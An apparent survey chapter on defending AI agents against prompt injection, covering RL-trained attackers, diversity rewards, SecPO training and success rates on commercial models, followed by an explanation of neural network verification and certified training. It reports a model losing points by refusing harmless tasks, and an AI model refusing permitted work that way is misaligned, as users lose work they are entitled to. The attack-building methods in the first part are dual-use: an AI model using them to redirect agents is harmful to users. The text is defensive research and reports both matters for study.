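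### Why a more successful attacker may not help

A stronger attacker doesn't always produce better training data. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two published reinforcement-learning attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against a small open model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 training tasks and RL-Hammer on only 33%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to retrain the model separately on each attacker's successful attacks, and tried three new attacks on 40 test tasks. The most effective new attack succeeded on 47.5% of the tasks after training on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

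PISmith's data also did worse in two of three similar comparisons, but by only one or two tasks out of 40. The one large gap shows that a more successful attacker can leave a model weaker, but not how often this happens.

He and colleagues think the attackers found a few strategies that worked and kept rewording them. To test this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies. A grader scored, from 0 to 1, how fully the known strategies explained a new attack. As the two attackers collected more successes, their strategies got little better at explaining attacks from another source.

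He and colleagues therefore trained their own attacker with an extra reward:

extra reward = success × (1 − share explained),

where success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A successful rewording of a known strategy earns almost nothing extra, while a successful attack that the known strategies don't explain earns up to 1. When they retrained Qwen3-4B on this attacker's data by the same method, the worst-case success rate was 20.0%.

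He and colleagues also changed how the defender learns. A single pass-or-fail score treats an agent that ignored the attack but stopped too early the same as one that obeyed the attacker. They therefore added a separate score for each token, rewarding tokens that the model was more likely to write when told to ignore the planted text than when told to follow it.

The full method cut the success rates of two adaptive searches to between 0% and 10% on three models. The 10% rate was on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, where it had started at 92.5%. These figures come from only 40 tasks, so the true rate could be about 7% even where the measured rate was zero. The language model that wrote the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably have succeeded more often.

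### Changing what the model is compared with

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) improved both the attacks and the training objective of MetaSecAlign, the defense that evolutionary search had broken 96% of the time in "The Attacker Moves Second". MetaSecAlign trains on pairs of answers to an attacked input, a good one that does the user's task and a bad one that follows the attacker's instructions. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that rewards the model for preferring the good answer more strongly than the original, undefended model did.

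The trouble is that the original model often prefers the bad answer when it sees an attack, so even a modest improvement looks like success. Chen and colleagues compare the new model with the original model's behavior on the same input without the attack:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(good | attacked) / π(bad | attacked) ) − log( π₀(good | clean) / π₀(bad | clean) ) ] ).

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. DPO has the same formula with "attacked" in place of "clean".

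Suppose the original model favors the bad answer by 99 to 1 under attack and the good answer by 1,000 to 1 without one. Partway through training, the new model gives both answers equal probability under attack. DPO compares these even odds with the original 99 to 1, and because they are a large improvement, it pushes the model less strongly toward the good answer. The new loss compares them with 1,000 to 1, which they fall far short of, so it pushes about 1.7 times as hard as DPO when β = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used.

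Chen and colleagues also replaced MetaSecAlign's simple training attacks with attacks found by search. For each training example, a language model proposed eight attacks in each of 30 rounds, and they kept the best of the 240. They ran this search against a model with 8 billion parameters, then reused the attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion. The table shows how often three attack methods not used in training succeeded against the larger model on simple instruction-following tasks. The first two methods had up to 800 attempts per task, and PISmith had ten.

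| Attack | MetaSecAlign | With stronger training attacks | With the new loss as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

The protection carried over to agents, although the training examples contained none. On 80 AgentDojo tasks, evolutionary search with up to 800 attempts succeeded 81.3% of the time against the original model, 78.8% against MetaSecAlign and 8.8% against the new version. The new version also withstood instructions written on images in every test, with up to 1,600 attempts, although its training used only text. It completed about as many ordinary tasks as the original model.

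The attacks that still succeed resemble social engineering more than open commands. On DTaP-Bench, a set of realistic agent tasks with fixed attacks, 140 of 1,838 attacks succeeded. In 75 of those cases the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not notice the attack.

The method requires the software to label which text the model should trust. Chen and colleagues tested their main method only with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off.

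### Success rates on commercial models

Chen and colleagues also give outside figures for commercial models. In their test on DTaP-Bench, 20.8% of the fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, one of the models OpenAI had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. The benchmark's developers reported 8.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The two models ran inside different agent software, which can affect the success rate, so the gap may not be due to the models alone.

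A low attack success rate can also come partly from excessive caution. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to change their plans because of what they read. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, and even the undefended Qwen3.6-27B completed 71.7%. Chen and colleagues found that Opus 5 lost many points by refusing harmless tasks. The same caution may partly explain its 2.0% attack success rate over fifteen attempts, mentioned earlier. The researchers conclude that nobody has solved prompt injection yet.

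### What repeated attempts add up to

An attack that rarely works can still succeed if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, a developer would have to reduce p to about 0.01%.

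Real attempts are usually not independent. The earlier figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for fifteen, whereas fifteen independent attempts at 3.1% would give about 38%. This is probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In the extreme case, an attack always works on 1% of tasks and never on the rest, so repeating it on the same task doesn't help.

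Attackers do better when they learn from their failures. In an experiment by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker that revised its drafts after each response succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

An attacker can also attack many people once each instead of one person many times. If a planted text works in 1% of inboxes, sending it to a million people succeeds about 10,000 times, even if the other 990,000 inboxes are safe. The Gemini figures are closest to this case, because they give the share of conversations in which a single fixed text works.

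### Higher costs or familiar attacks?

These results may mean that retraining makes attacks difficult enough to put off most attackers. Alternatively, models may be learning to resist only the attacks their developers know how to generate, so a different kind of attacker would still find them easy to break.

The best evidence for rising costs comes from Chen and colleagues. Among attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo, the average cost rose from $5.92 against the original model to $34.90 against the retrained one, and the average number of queries rose from 109 to 227. The figures for the retrained model are based on only seven successful attacks. The protection also carried over to new attack methods, to agents and to images, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorized its training attacks.

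The Gemini results support the more pessimistic reading, since the retrained model stopped most old attacks but few of TAP's new ones when it used the calendar tool. Nine rounds of retraining in Go had a similar outcome. The GPT-5.6 results fall between the two readings. The model resisted many attacks in areas that OpenAI had kept out of its training, but in the hardest of these tests a large share of attacks still succeeded.

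Retraining probably does stop attackers who reuse known methods or give up quickly. It is still unclear whether retraining stops determined attackers, because developers have mostly tested their models against the same attackers they used in training.

An independent team could settle this by training a new attacker against each finished model, without using the developer's attacker or its data. The team would record how much computing power and how many queries the attacker needed to succeed on, say, half of a fixed set of tasks. If that amount rose steadily from one release to the next, retraining would be making attacks harder in general. If it stayed level while old attacks failed more often, the models would be learning to resist only familiar attacks. The team could also sort the successful attacks by strategy, as He and colleagues did, to see whether the new attacks used new strategies.

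Dollar costs alone would not be enough for this comparison, because attacks are also getting cheaper. Chen and colleagues have released a cheaper version of their evolutionary search that can make 800 attempts on each of 80 tasks for less than $200 in total. That is less than $2.50 per task, under a tenth of the average cost of a successful attack on their retrained model. If the cheaper search is about as effective as the original, the savings more than cancel the cost that retraining added.

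## How does a verifier prove a property of a neural network?

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a precisely stated property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a given set or to find an input that violates it. Unlike a failed attack, a correct proof rules out every attack within that set, however much computing power the attacker has.

A network with one input and two internal units is enough to show the main methods:

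y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1.

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It is one of the most common building blocks of neural networks.

Suppose we want to prove that the output y is always below 0.6. A plot shows that it is, since y is 0 until x reaches 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. A verifier has to reach the same conclusion by calculation, because nobody can plot a function of the 3,072 numbers in a small color image.

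### The verification problem

Verifiers search for a counterexample, an input that meets the property's conditions on the input but violates its requirement on the output. In the example, a counterexample would be an x between −1 and 1 for which y is at least 0.6. If the verifier shows that no such x exists, the property holds.

Verifiers usually report "sat" (satisfiable) if a counterexample exists and "unsat" if none does, so a developer hopes for "unsat". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the verifiers' annual competition uses this convention.

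Local robustness fits this form. For a classifier with ten categories, the input condition might be that every color value stays within 8/255 of its value in the original image. A violation is any such image on which a wrong category scores at least as high as the right one, and the verifier has to rule this out for all nine wrong categories.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives other examples. A bank might want to prove that a loan decision never changes when only the applicant's gender does. An engineer might want to prove that a small network always gives the same answer as the larger one it will replace. Both properties compare two outputs, so the verifier has to reason about two networks, or two copies of one, at once. Bollig also points out how hard it would be to define exactly which pictures show a dog. A verifier therefore can't check that a network labels every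 dog correctly, only that its label stays the same under small changes to particular pictures.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. A program that returns "unknown" for every property is sound but useless, while one that reports a proof after testing a million random inputs is unsound. Developers can often accept an incomplete verifier, because an "unknown" leaves them no worse off than before, but a false proof could lead them to deploy an unsafe network.

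### Why ReLU units make the problem hard

Without its ReLUs, a network would be a single linear function, and finding the worst input would be as easy as it was for the linear classifier in the first section. Each ReLU is either active, passing on a positive input, or inactive, outputting zero. Once we fix the state of every ReLU, the network becomes linear again. The search for a counterexample is then a linear program, a set of linear inequalities that standard software can solve quickly.

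The example has two units and therefore four combinations:

1. If both are inactive, y is 0.
2. If only the first is active, x lies between 0 and 0.5 and y = x, so y is at most 0.5.
3. If both are active, x is at least 0.5 and y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, so y is again at most 0.5.
4. If only the second were active, x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5, which is impossible.

No combination allows y to reach 0.6, which proves the property. This method is sound and complete, but a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

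Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no method can avoid this kind of growth on every network if, as computer scientists have long believed, NP-complete problems have no fast solution. They presented a proof that verification is NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, and nobody has found one.

The proof encodes logical formulas as small networks. It starts from 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three variables or their opposites, such as

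(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C).

The task is to find out whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. To build the network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and use three kinds of parts:

- **Not:** 1 − a.
- **Or:** 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all are 0.
- **And:** the sum of the clauses' outputs. This equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

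For the formula above, setting A to 1 and the other variables to 0 makes both clauses output 1, so the network outputs 2 and the formula is true. A verifier that searches for an input with output 2 is searching for a solution to the formula. If it were fast on every network, it would also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

However, a network's inputs can be any real numbers, not just 0 and 1. If every variable is ½, so is every opposite, and each clause outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 1. Every formula would then seem to have a solution. The network needs another part that excludes the values in between. Katz and colleagues included one, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that it let every value between 0 and 1 through. Their replacement computes

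ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when a is 0 or 1. The verifier must then find an input that makes this part zero for every variable.

NP-completeness also requires a quick way to confirm a "sat" answer. Katz and colleagues proposed running the network on the counterexample, but did not show that some counterexample always has a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active, since a linear program can settle everything else. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number has a fixed limit, the time to solve the problem grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the network. The problem remains NP-complete even with one layer of ReLUs and one output.

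These results concern the worst case. Many real networks are easier to verify, because most of their combinations of active and inactive units are impossible or irrelevant to the property.

### Constraint solving with Reluplex

Constraint solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. A developer can encode a network for a solver by writing each ReLU as two cases, where the output is 0 if the input z ≤ 0 and z if z > 0. Bollig shows that, with this encoding, an algorithm can decide whether a ReLU network satisfies any property that uses only linear arithmetic and logic. However, a general-purpose solver may have to check exponentially many combinations of cases one by one.

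Reluplex puts off choosing between the cases for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. The simplex method starts from trial values for all the variables and repairs violated conditions one at a time. Reluplex also lets the trial values temporarily violate ReLU conditions.

Call the outputs of the two units in the example a and b, so that y = a − 2b. A simplified search for a counterexample goes like this:

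1. Start with x = 0, a = 0.6 and b = 0. Then y = 0.6, as required, but a should be ReLU(0) = 0.
2. Repair the first unit by raising x to 0.6. Now b should be 0.1.
3. Repair the second unit by setting b = 0.1. This lowers y to 0.4, so a has to rise to 0.8, which breaks the first unit again.
4. Raise x to 0.8. Now b should be 0.3, and a would have to rise to 1.2, which is impossible because x is at most 1.

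Each repair undoes an earlier one. After Reluplex has repaired the same unit too many times (five in the published tests), it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. If a counterexample exists, the repairs may find it without any split.

Reluplex saves more work by tracking each variable's range. If a unit's input can't be negative in the current branch, the unit must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units settled all the others. When a branch leads to a contradiction, Reluplex also identifies the earlier split that caused it and returns directly to that split. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes another tool, NeuralSAT, which also records the conflicting combination of unit states as a new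 rule so that it never tries that combination again.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft as input, and recommends either a turn or "clear of conflict". Together the networks use less than 3 megabytes and could replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes.

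In a first comparison on eight simple queries, two general-purpose constraint solvers answered two queries each within four hours, and two others answered none. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Every query had a counterexample, so the comparison measured how well the solvers find counterexamples, not how well they prove properties.

Reluplex then proved that 42 of the networks never recommend "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Another property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, or about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations.

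### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A developer can describe each ReLU with a switch s that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. For the first unit of the example, whose output is a, the conditions are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ M·s, a ≤ x + M·(1 − s).

M is a constant at least as large as the maximum possible |x|. The conditions force a = x when s = 1 and a = 0 when s = 0.

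A solver for such programs first lets the switches take fractional values, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program, and then tries 0 and 1 for one switch at a time. The choice of M strongly affects how tightly the linear program bounds a. With M = 1, the smallest value allowed here, adding the last two conditions gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2. With M = 100, the same sum gives only a ≤ 50 + x/2, which rules out almost nothing.

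This may partly explain why Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, did poorly in the comparison by Katz and colleagues. The encoding used a "very large" M. Gurobi solved three of the eight queries almost immediately but timed out on the five that required splitting. Mixed-integer programming works better when another method first finds tight limits for every unit. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, still uses it this way for smaller networks.

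### Interval bounds

The cheapest way to find such limits is to track the smallest and largest value that each unit could have. In the example:

- The first unit's input is x, between −1 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1.
- The second unit's input is x − 0.5, between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output is between 0 and 0.5.
- The output y is largest when the first unit is at its maximum and the second at its minimum, which gives y ≤ 1 − 2·0 = 1.

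An upper bound of 1 is correct but doesn't prove that y stays below 0.6. The calculation assumes that the first unit outputs 1, which requires x = 1, and that the second outputs 0, which requires x ≤ 0.5. Intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x. For the same reason, they put x − x somewhere between −2 and 2. In a deep network, each layer starts from the loose ranges of the previous one, so the error tends to grow.

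Interval analysis is sound but incomplete. It takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the network's input. It replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one never below it and one never above it. A unit whose own input is always positive or always negative, called a stable unit, is already linear and needs no replacement.

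For an unstable unit with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, the lines are

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

To find an upper bound on y, the verifier needs the upper line for the first unit, which has a positive weight, and the lower line for the second, which has a negative weight. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (x + 1)/2, the same limit that the mixed-integer program gave with M = 1. The lower line is α(x − 0.5). Together they give

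y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = 0.5 + α + (0.5 − 2α)·x.

Because x is between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is at most 0.5 + α + |0.5 − 2α|. At α = 0 this is 1, no better than the interval bound. At α = 1 it is 3, which is worse. The best choice is α = 0.25, where the terms with x cancel and leave y ≤ 0.75.

In a network with many layers, the verifier starts with the output and works backward, replacing each unit with the appropriate line until the expression depends only on the input. It needs the range of each unstable unit to draw these lines, so it first does the same calculation for the earlier layers.

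α,β-CROWN gets the α in its name from a step that adjusts these slopes by gradient-based optimization, for the intermediate ranges as well as the final bound. The optimizer doesn't have to find the best slopes for the result to be sound, because every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. A poor choice only makes the bound looser.

Other verifiers use zonotopes, sets in which every value is a center plus adjustable amounts of some shared terms. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that zonotopes pass through linear layers exactly and record which values vary together. Each unstable ReLU adds one new term to cover the error of approximating it by a line. The usual version bounds the ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). For the second unit of the example, that slope is 0.5/2 = 0.25, which happens to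 be the best α, so a zonotope also gives 0.75.

No choice of α improves on 0.75 here, because the upper line for the first unit gives 0.75 at x = 0.5, where the true output is 0.5. The verifier has to divide the problem to get a tighter bound.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines cheap bounds with splitting:

1. Compute an upper bound on the output for the whole problem.
2. If the bound proves the property, stop. If a tested input violates the property, return it as a counterexample.
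3. Otherwise, split the problem into two branches, for instance by making one unstable unit active in one branch and inactive in the other.
4. Repeat for each branch until every branch has a proof or one yields a counterexample.

In the example, the bound of 0.75 is too high, so the verifier splits the first unit, which changes state at x = 0. If x ≤ 0, both units are inactive and y = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first unit's output is exactly x, and only the second needs a relaxation:

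y ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) = α + (1 − 2α)·x.

At α = 0.5, the x terms cancel, leaving y ≤ 0.5. Neither branch can reach 0.6, so the proof is complete. The value 0.5 is also the true maximum.

This split narrowed the range of x itself. In a deep network, the verifier usually splits a unit in a middle layer, which puts a complicated condition on many inputs at once. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to an efficient way of using such conditions.

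Suppose we split the second unit of the example instead, take the branch where it is active (x ≥ 0.5), and leave the range of x as it was. The bound is then

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2(x − 0.5) = 1.5 − 1.5x.

This bound reaches 3 at x = −1, which is outside this branch. Within the branch, x − 0.5 is never negative, so adding β(x − 0.5) to the right-hand side keeps the bound valid there for any β ≥ 0. With β = 1.5, the x terms cancel, leaving a bound of 0.75. The verifier can optimize β together with α.

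According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN runs these calculations on graphics processors. It also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that exclude some of the impossible values a relaxation allows without excluding any real solutions. In 2025 its developers added a step that removes the parts of a branch where the verifier has already ruled out a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues report that this step reduced the total running time by more than half on one set of problems about stable control.

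Branch and bound on ReLU states is complete for ReLU networks if it enforces all the split conditions. In the worst case it splits every unit, and each branch is then a linear program with no approximation.

### Tightness and cost

A tighter bound takes more work to compute but reduces the number of splits. We can see this in the example by halving the range of x, and then halving again every piece for which the bound is still too high:

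| Bounding method | Upper bound before any split | Pieces needed to prove y < 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 6 |
| Linear relaxation with α fixed at 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Linear relaxation with the best α | 0.75 | 2 |

With one input, the six pieces are easy to check, and intervals might be the fastest method here. But halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT therefore splits the inputs on smaller problems and the ReLUs on larger networks.

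The amount of computation also depends on how close the property is to being false. Plain intervals prove y < 1.1 without a split, but they need six pieces for y < 0.6 and nine for y < 0.51. They can never prove y ≤ 0.5, although it is true, because any piece that extends right from x = 0.5, however short, has an upper bound above 0.5. Linear relaxation proves it with one split at x = 0. A verifier can therefore use loose bounds when the safety margin is large, but needs tight bounds or many splits when it is small.

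### Counterexamples

Suppose we ask the verifier to prove the false claim that y stays below 0.4. The linear relaxation reaches its highest point, 0.75, at x = 0.5. The verifier runs the real network on x = 0.5, gets y = 0.5, and returns this input as a counterexample. For an image classifier, the counterexample would be a complete list of pixel values.

The same point is a false alarm when the limit is 0.6, because the relaxation gives 0.75 at x = 0.5 but the network gives only 0.5. A verifier therefore has to run the network on any candidate counterexample before reporting it.

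A confirmed counterexample to robustness is an adversarial example, and anyone can check it by running the network. An attack can miss a counterexample that exists, whereas a complete verifier keeps searching until it finds one or has covered every case. For example, if PGD starts below x = 0, both units are inactive, the slope of y is zero, and the attack never moves. About half of all random starting points fail in this way. A few restarts would solve the problem here, but counterexamples in a large network may be much harder to reach.

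Verifiers often use attacks too. For example, Kaulen and colleagues report that the verifier NNV first tries a fixed number of sample inputs and starts its proof methods only if none of them is a counterexample.

A verifier's counterexample can also barely violate the property. An attack usually pushes the output as far as it can, but a solver checking the requirement y < 0.4 only has to find an input that gives y ≥ 0.4, so it may return one where y is exactly 0.4. A tiny rounding difference can then decide whether the counterexample is valid.

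Ladner and colleagues changed the competition's rules in 2026 for this reason. The organizers run the network themselves, and the submitted input must meet the input conditions exactly. If the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organizers don't use its answer to penalize another tool that claims a proof. Earlier rules also allowed a small tolerance on the input, so one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to a slightly looser version, and both could count as correct.

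A valid counterexample can mean that the property is too strict, not that the network is wrong. Reluplex found inputs on which 35 of the ACAS Xu networks rated "clear of conflict" as the worst option although the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues report that this behavior later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous recommendation, so they may continue a turn that is no longer necessary.

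### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but users normally have to trust a complicated verifier when it answers "unsat". Some verifiers therefore also produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check.

Such a proof is a tree. Each fork is a split, and each end point, or leaf, is a branch where the verifier ruled out a counterexample. The checker must confirm that the branches at each fork cover every possibility and that the argument at each leaf is correct.

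The argument at a leaf can be a list of weights. The checker multiplies each known inequality by its weight and adds up the results. In the example's branch with x ≥ 0, the output is y = x − 2b, where b is the output of the second unit. Two inequalities hold for every ReLU of this form:

- b ≥ 0, or −b ≤ 0
- b ≥ x − 0.5, or x − b ≤ 0.5

Adding the two inequalities with a weight of 1 each gives x − 2b ≤ 0.5. So y is at most 0.5 in this branch, which rules out a counterexample with y ≥ 0.6. These weights are equivalent to the earlier choice of α = 0.5, which gave half of the second unit's weight to each inequality.

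*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) states the general rule. Suppose the known inequalities are A·v ≤ c, where v lists the variables, and the verifier claims that g·v ≤ t. A list of weights λ proves the claim if it passes three tests:

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = gᵀ, λᵀc ≤ t.

The first test checks that no weight reverses an inequality. The second checks that the weighted sum has the claimed left-hand side, and the third checks that the sum's limit is low enough. The Farkas lemma guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some list of weights combines them into an obvious contradiction such as 0 ≥ 0.1. The verifier may find the weights by any method, including a fast one that rounds its numbers, because the checker tests them with exact fractions, using only multiplication and addition.

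*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such proofs to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex. Marabou stores a list of weights at each leaf, and a separate program checks them. The check failed for only 77 leaves. The proofs cover everything except Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the search begins, so users still have to trust that step.

The checker could contain mistakes too, though it is much shorter than the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a checker for Marabou's proofs written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The paper also proves in Imandra that if the checker accepts a proof, the network has no counterexample. Users still have to trust Imandra and the description of the network and property, but not Marabou's search.

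The main drawback is the size of the proofs. Each leaf needs only a short argument, since *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) shows that a contradiction among inequalities in d variables never needs more than d + 1 nonzero weights. But a tree has one more leaf than it has splits, so at 37,000 splits per network, a proof of the ACAS Xu property about distant aircraft would have about 37,000 leaves. A counterexample to the same property consists of only five numbers. This imbalance is probably unavoidable in the worst case, because most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems do not always have short proofs that no solution exists.

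Producing proofs also slows the verifier down. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), large proofs use a lot of memory, and the verifier has to switch off some optimizations that the proof format doesn't support. The paper proposes proving the property for a simplified network and also proving that the result carries over to the original.

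*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens proofs after the search. Verifiers derive many intermediate facts, such as tighter ranges for particular units, that the final proof doesn't need. The method traces which facts each leaf depends on and deletes the rest, so the checker has less to process. It adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

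## Can networks be trained or built so that they are provable?

Verifiers do poorly on networks not designed for verification. Adversarial training doesn't help much. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues note in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) that proofs for adversarially trained networks take an infeasible amount of time. Developers can instead make the verifier's bounds part of training, or build the network so that the property holds whatever weights it learns. Both approaches have so far greatly reduced the accuracy of image classifiers.

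### Training on interval bounds

In certified training, the developer minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The most successful methods compute it with interval bounds, a technique called interval bound propagation (IBP). One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a training image and the range that each color value may occupy, such as its original value plus or minus 8/255.
2. Pass these ranges through the network to find the lowest and highest possible score for each class.
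3. Compute the loss as if the correct class had its lowest score and every wrong class had its highest.
4. Adjust the weights to lower this loss.

Suppose the image shows a dog, the score for "dog" lies between 2 and 5, and the score for "cat" lies between 1 and 3. Step 3 uses 2 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", even if no single image in the set produces both. Training pushes the two ranges apart. Once the lowest "dog" score is above the highest score of every other class, the image provably has no adversarial example in the set.

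Certified training can work with loose bounds because it adapts the network to them. For x between 0 and 1, the networks 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) give the same outputs. Interval bounds put the first between −2 and 3, and the second between 0 and 1. Certified training penalizes the first network for its large, canceling weights and moves it toward the second.

That penalty also explains much of the lost accuracy, because networks use canceling weights to represent complicated functions. Applying it in full from the start can destabilize training, so developers raise ε gradually from zero and often begin with the ordinary loss.

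### Why looser bounds often train better

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested whether tighter bounds, which prove more about a finished network, are also better for training. They trained the same network on handwritten digits with several kinds of bound, at ε = 0.3. They measured the tightness of each bound separately, by how much it could prove about an ordinarily trained network.

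| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals only at unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (intervals, then linear relaxation for the output) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN (linear relaxation throughout) | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The tighter bounds did worse because they are harder to optimize. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one bound is always tighter than another, a perfect optimizer could certify at least as many inputs with the tighter one. hBox is always tighter than interval bounds, yet it gave lower certified accuracy, so the optimizer must have missed better weights.

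One cause is that some tight bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, give the example of a network with a single unit:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1.

CROWN, as used in training, gives the lower line of an unstable ReLU a slope of either 0 or 1, whichever fits better overall. When w is zero or slightly below, the slope is 0 and the lower bound on y is 1, which is exact. When w is slightly above zero, the slope is 1 and the bound drops to w, which is close to 0. Suppose w is 0.2 and the goal of training is to raise the bound. The gradient points toward larger values of w, although moving w just below zero would raise the bound from 0.2 to 1. The interval bound has no such jump and is exact for every w in this example.

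The other cause is sensitivity. Even when the loss from a tight bound has no jumps, it can rise and fall many times as the weights change, so training can get stuck at a poor local minimum.

Balauca and colleagues tested this explanation by averaging the loss over many small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps and flattens the shallow minima. This smoothing raised certified accuracy with CROWN from 90.04% to 91.88%, slightly above the 91.23% that intervals gave without smoothing. In one test, random changes that were too small left a bad minimum in place, while changes ten times larger than the best setting flattened the loss almost completely.

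This is good evidence that optimization causes the paradox, but tight bounds still aren't the standard choice. CROWN's computation time grows with the square of the network's depth, while that of intervals grows only in proportion to it, and smoothing adds more computation.

### Combining attacks with bounds

An attack usually gives a loss that is too low, and interval bounds usually give one that is too high. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced, uses a weighted average of the two:

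loss = (1 − α) · (loss on the attacked image) + α · (loss from the interval bounds).

MTL stands for multi-task learning, and the two tasks are resistance to attacks and provability. If the attack loss is 0.5 and the bound loss is 3, the combined loss is 0.75 at α = 0.1 and 1.75 at α = 0.5. At α = 0 the method is ordinary adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is pure interval training.

The average isn't necessarily an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. A complete verifier does the proof after training, so the developer needs only enough of the bound loss to make that verification feasible. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues got the best results with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255, but needed an α of about 0.5 at ε = 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective.

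De Palma and colleagues found that the training losses closest to the true worst case did not produce the best networks, although researchers had often assumed they would. They estimated the true worst case by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each score difference. The training loss that produced the best network overestimated the worst case at a perturbation size of 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255.

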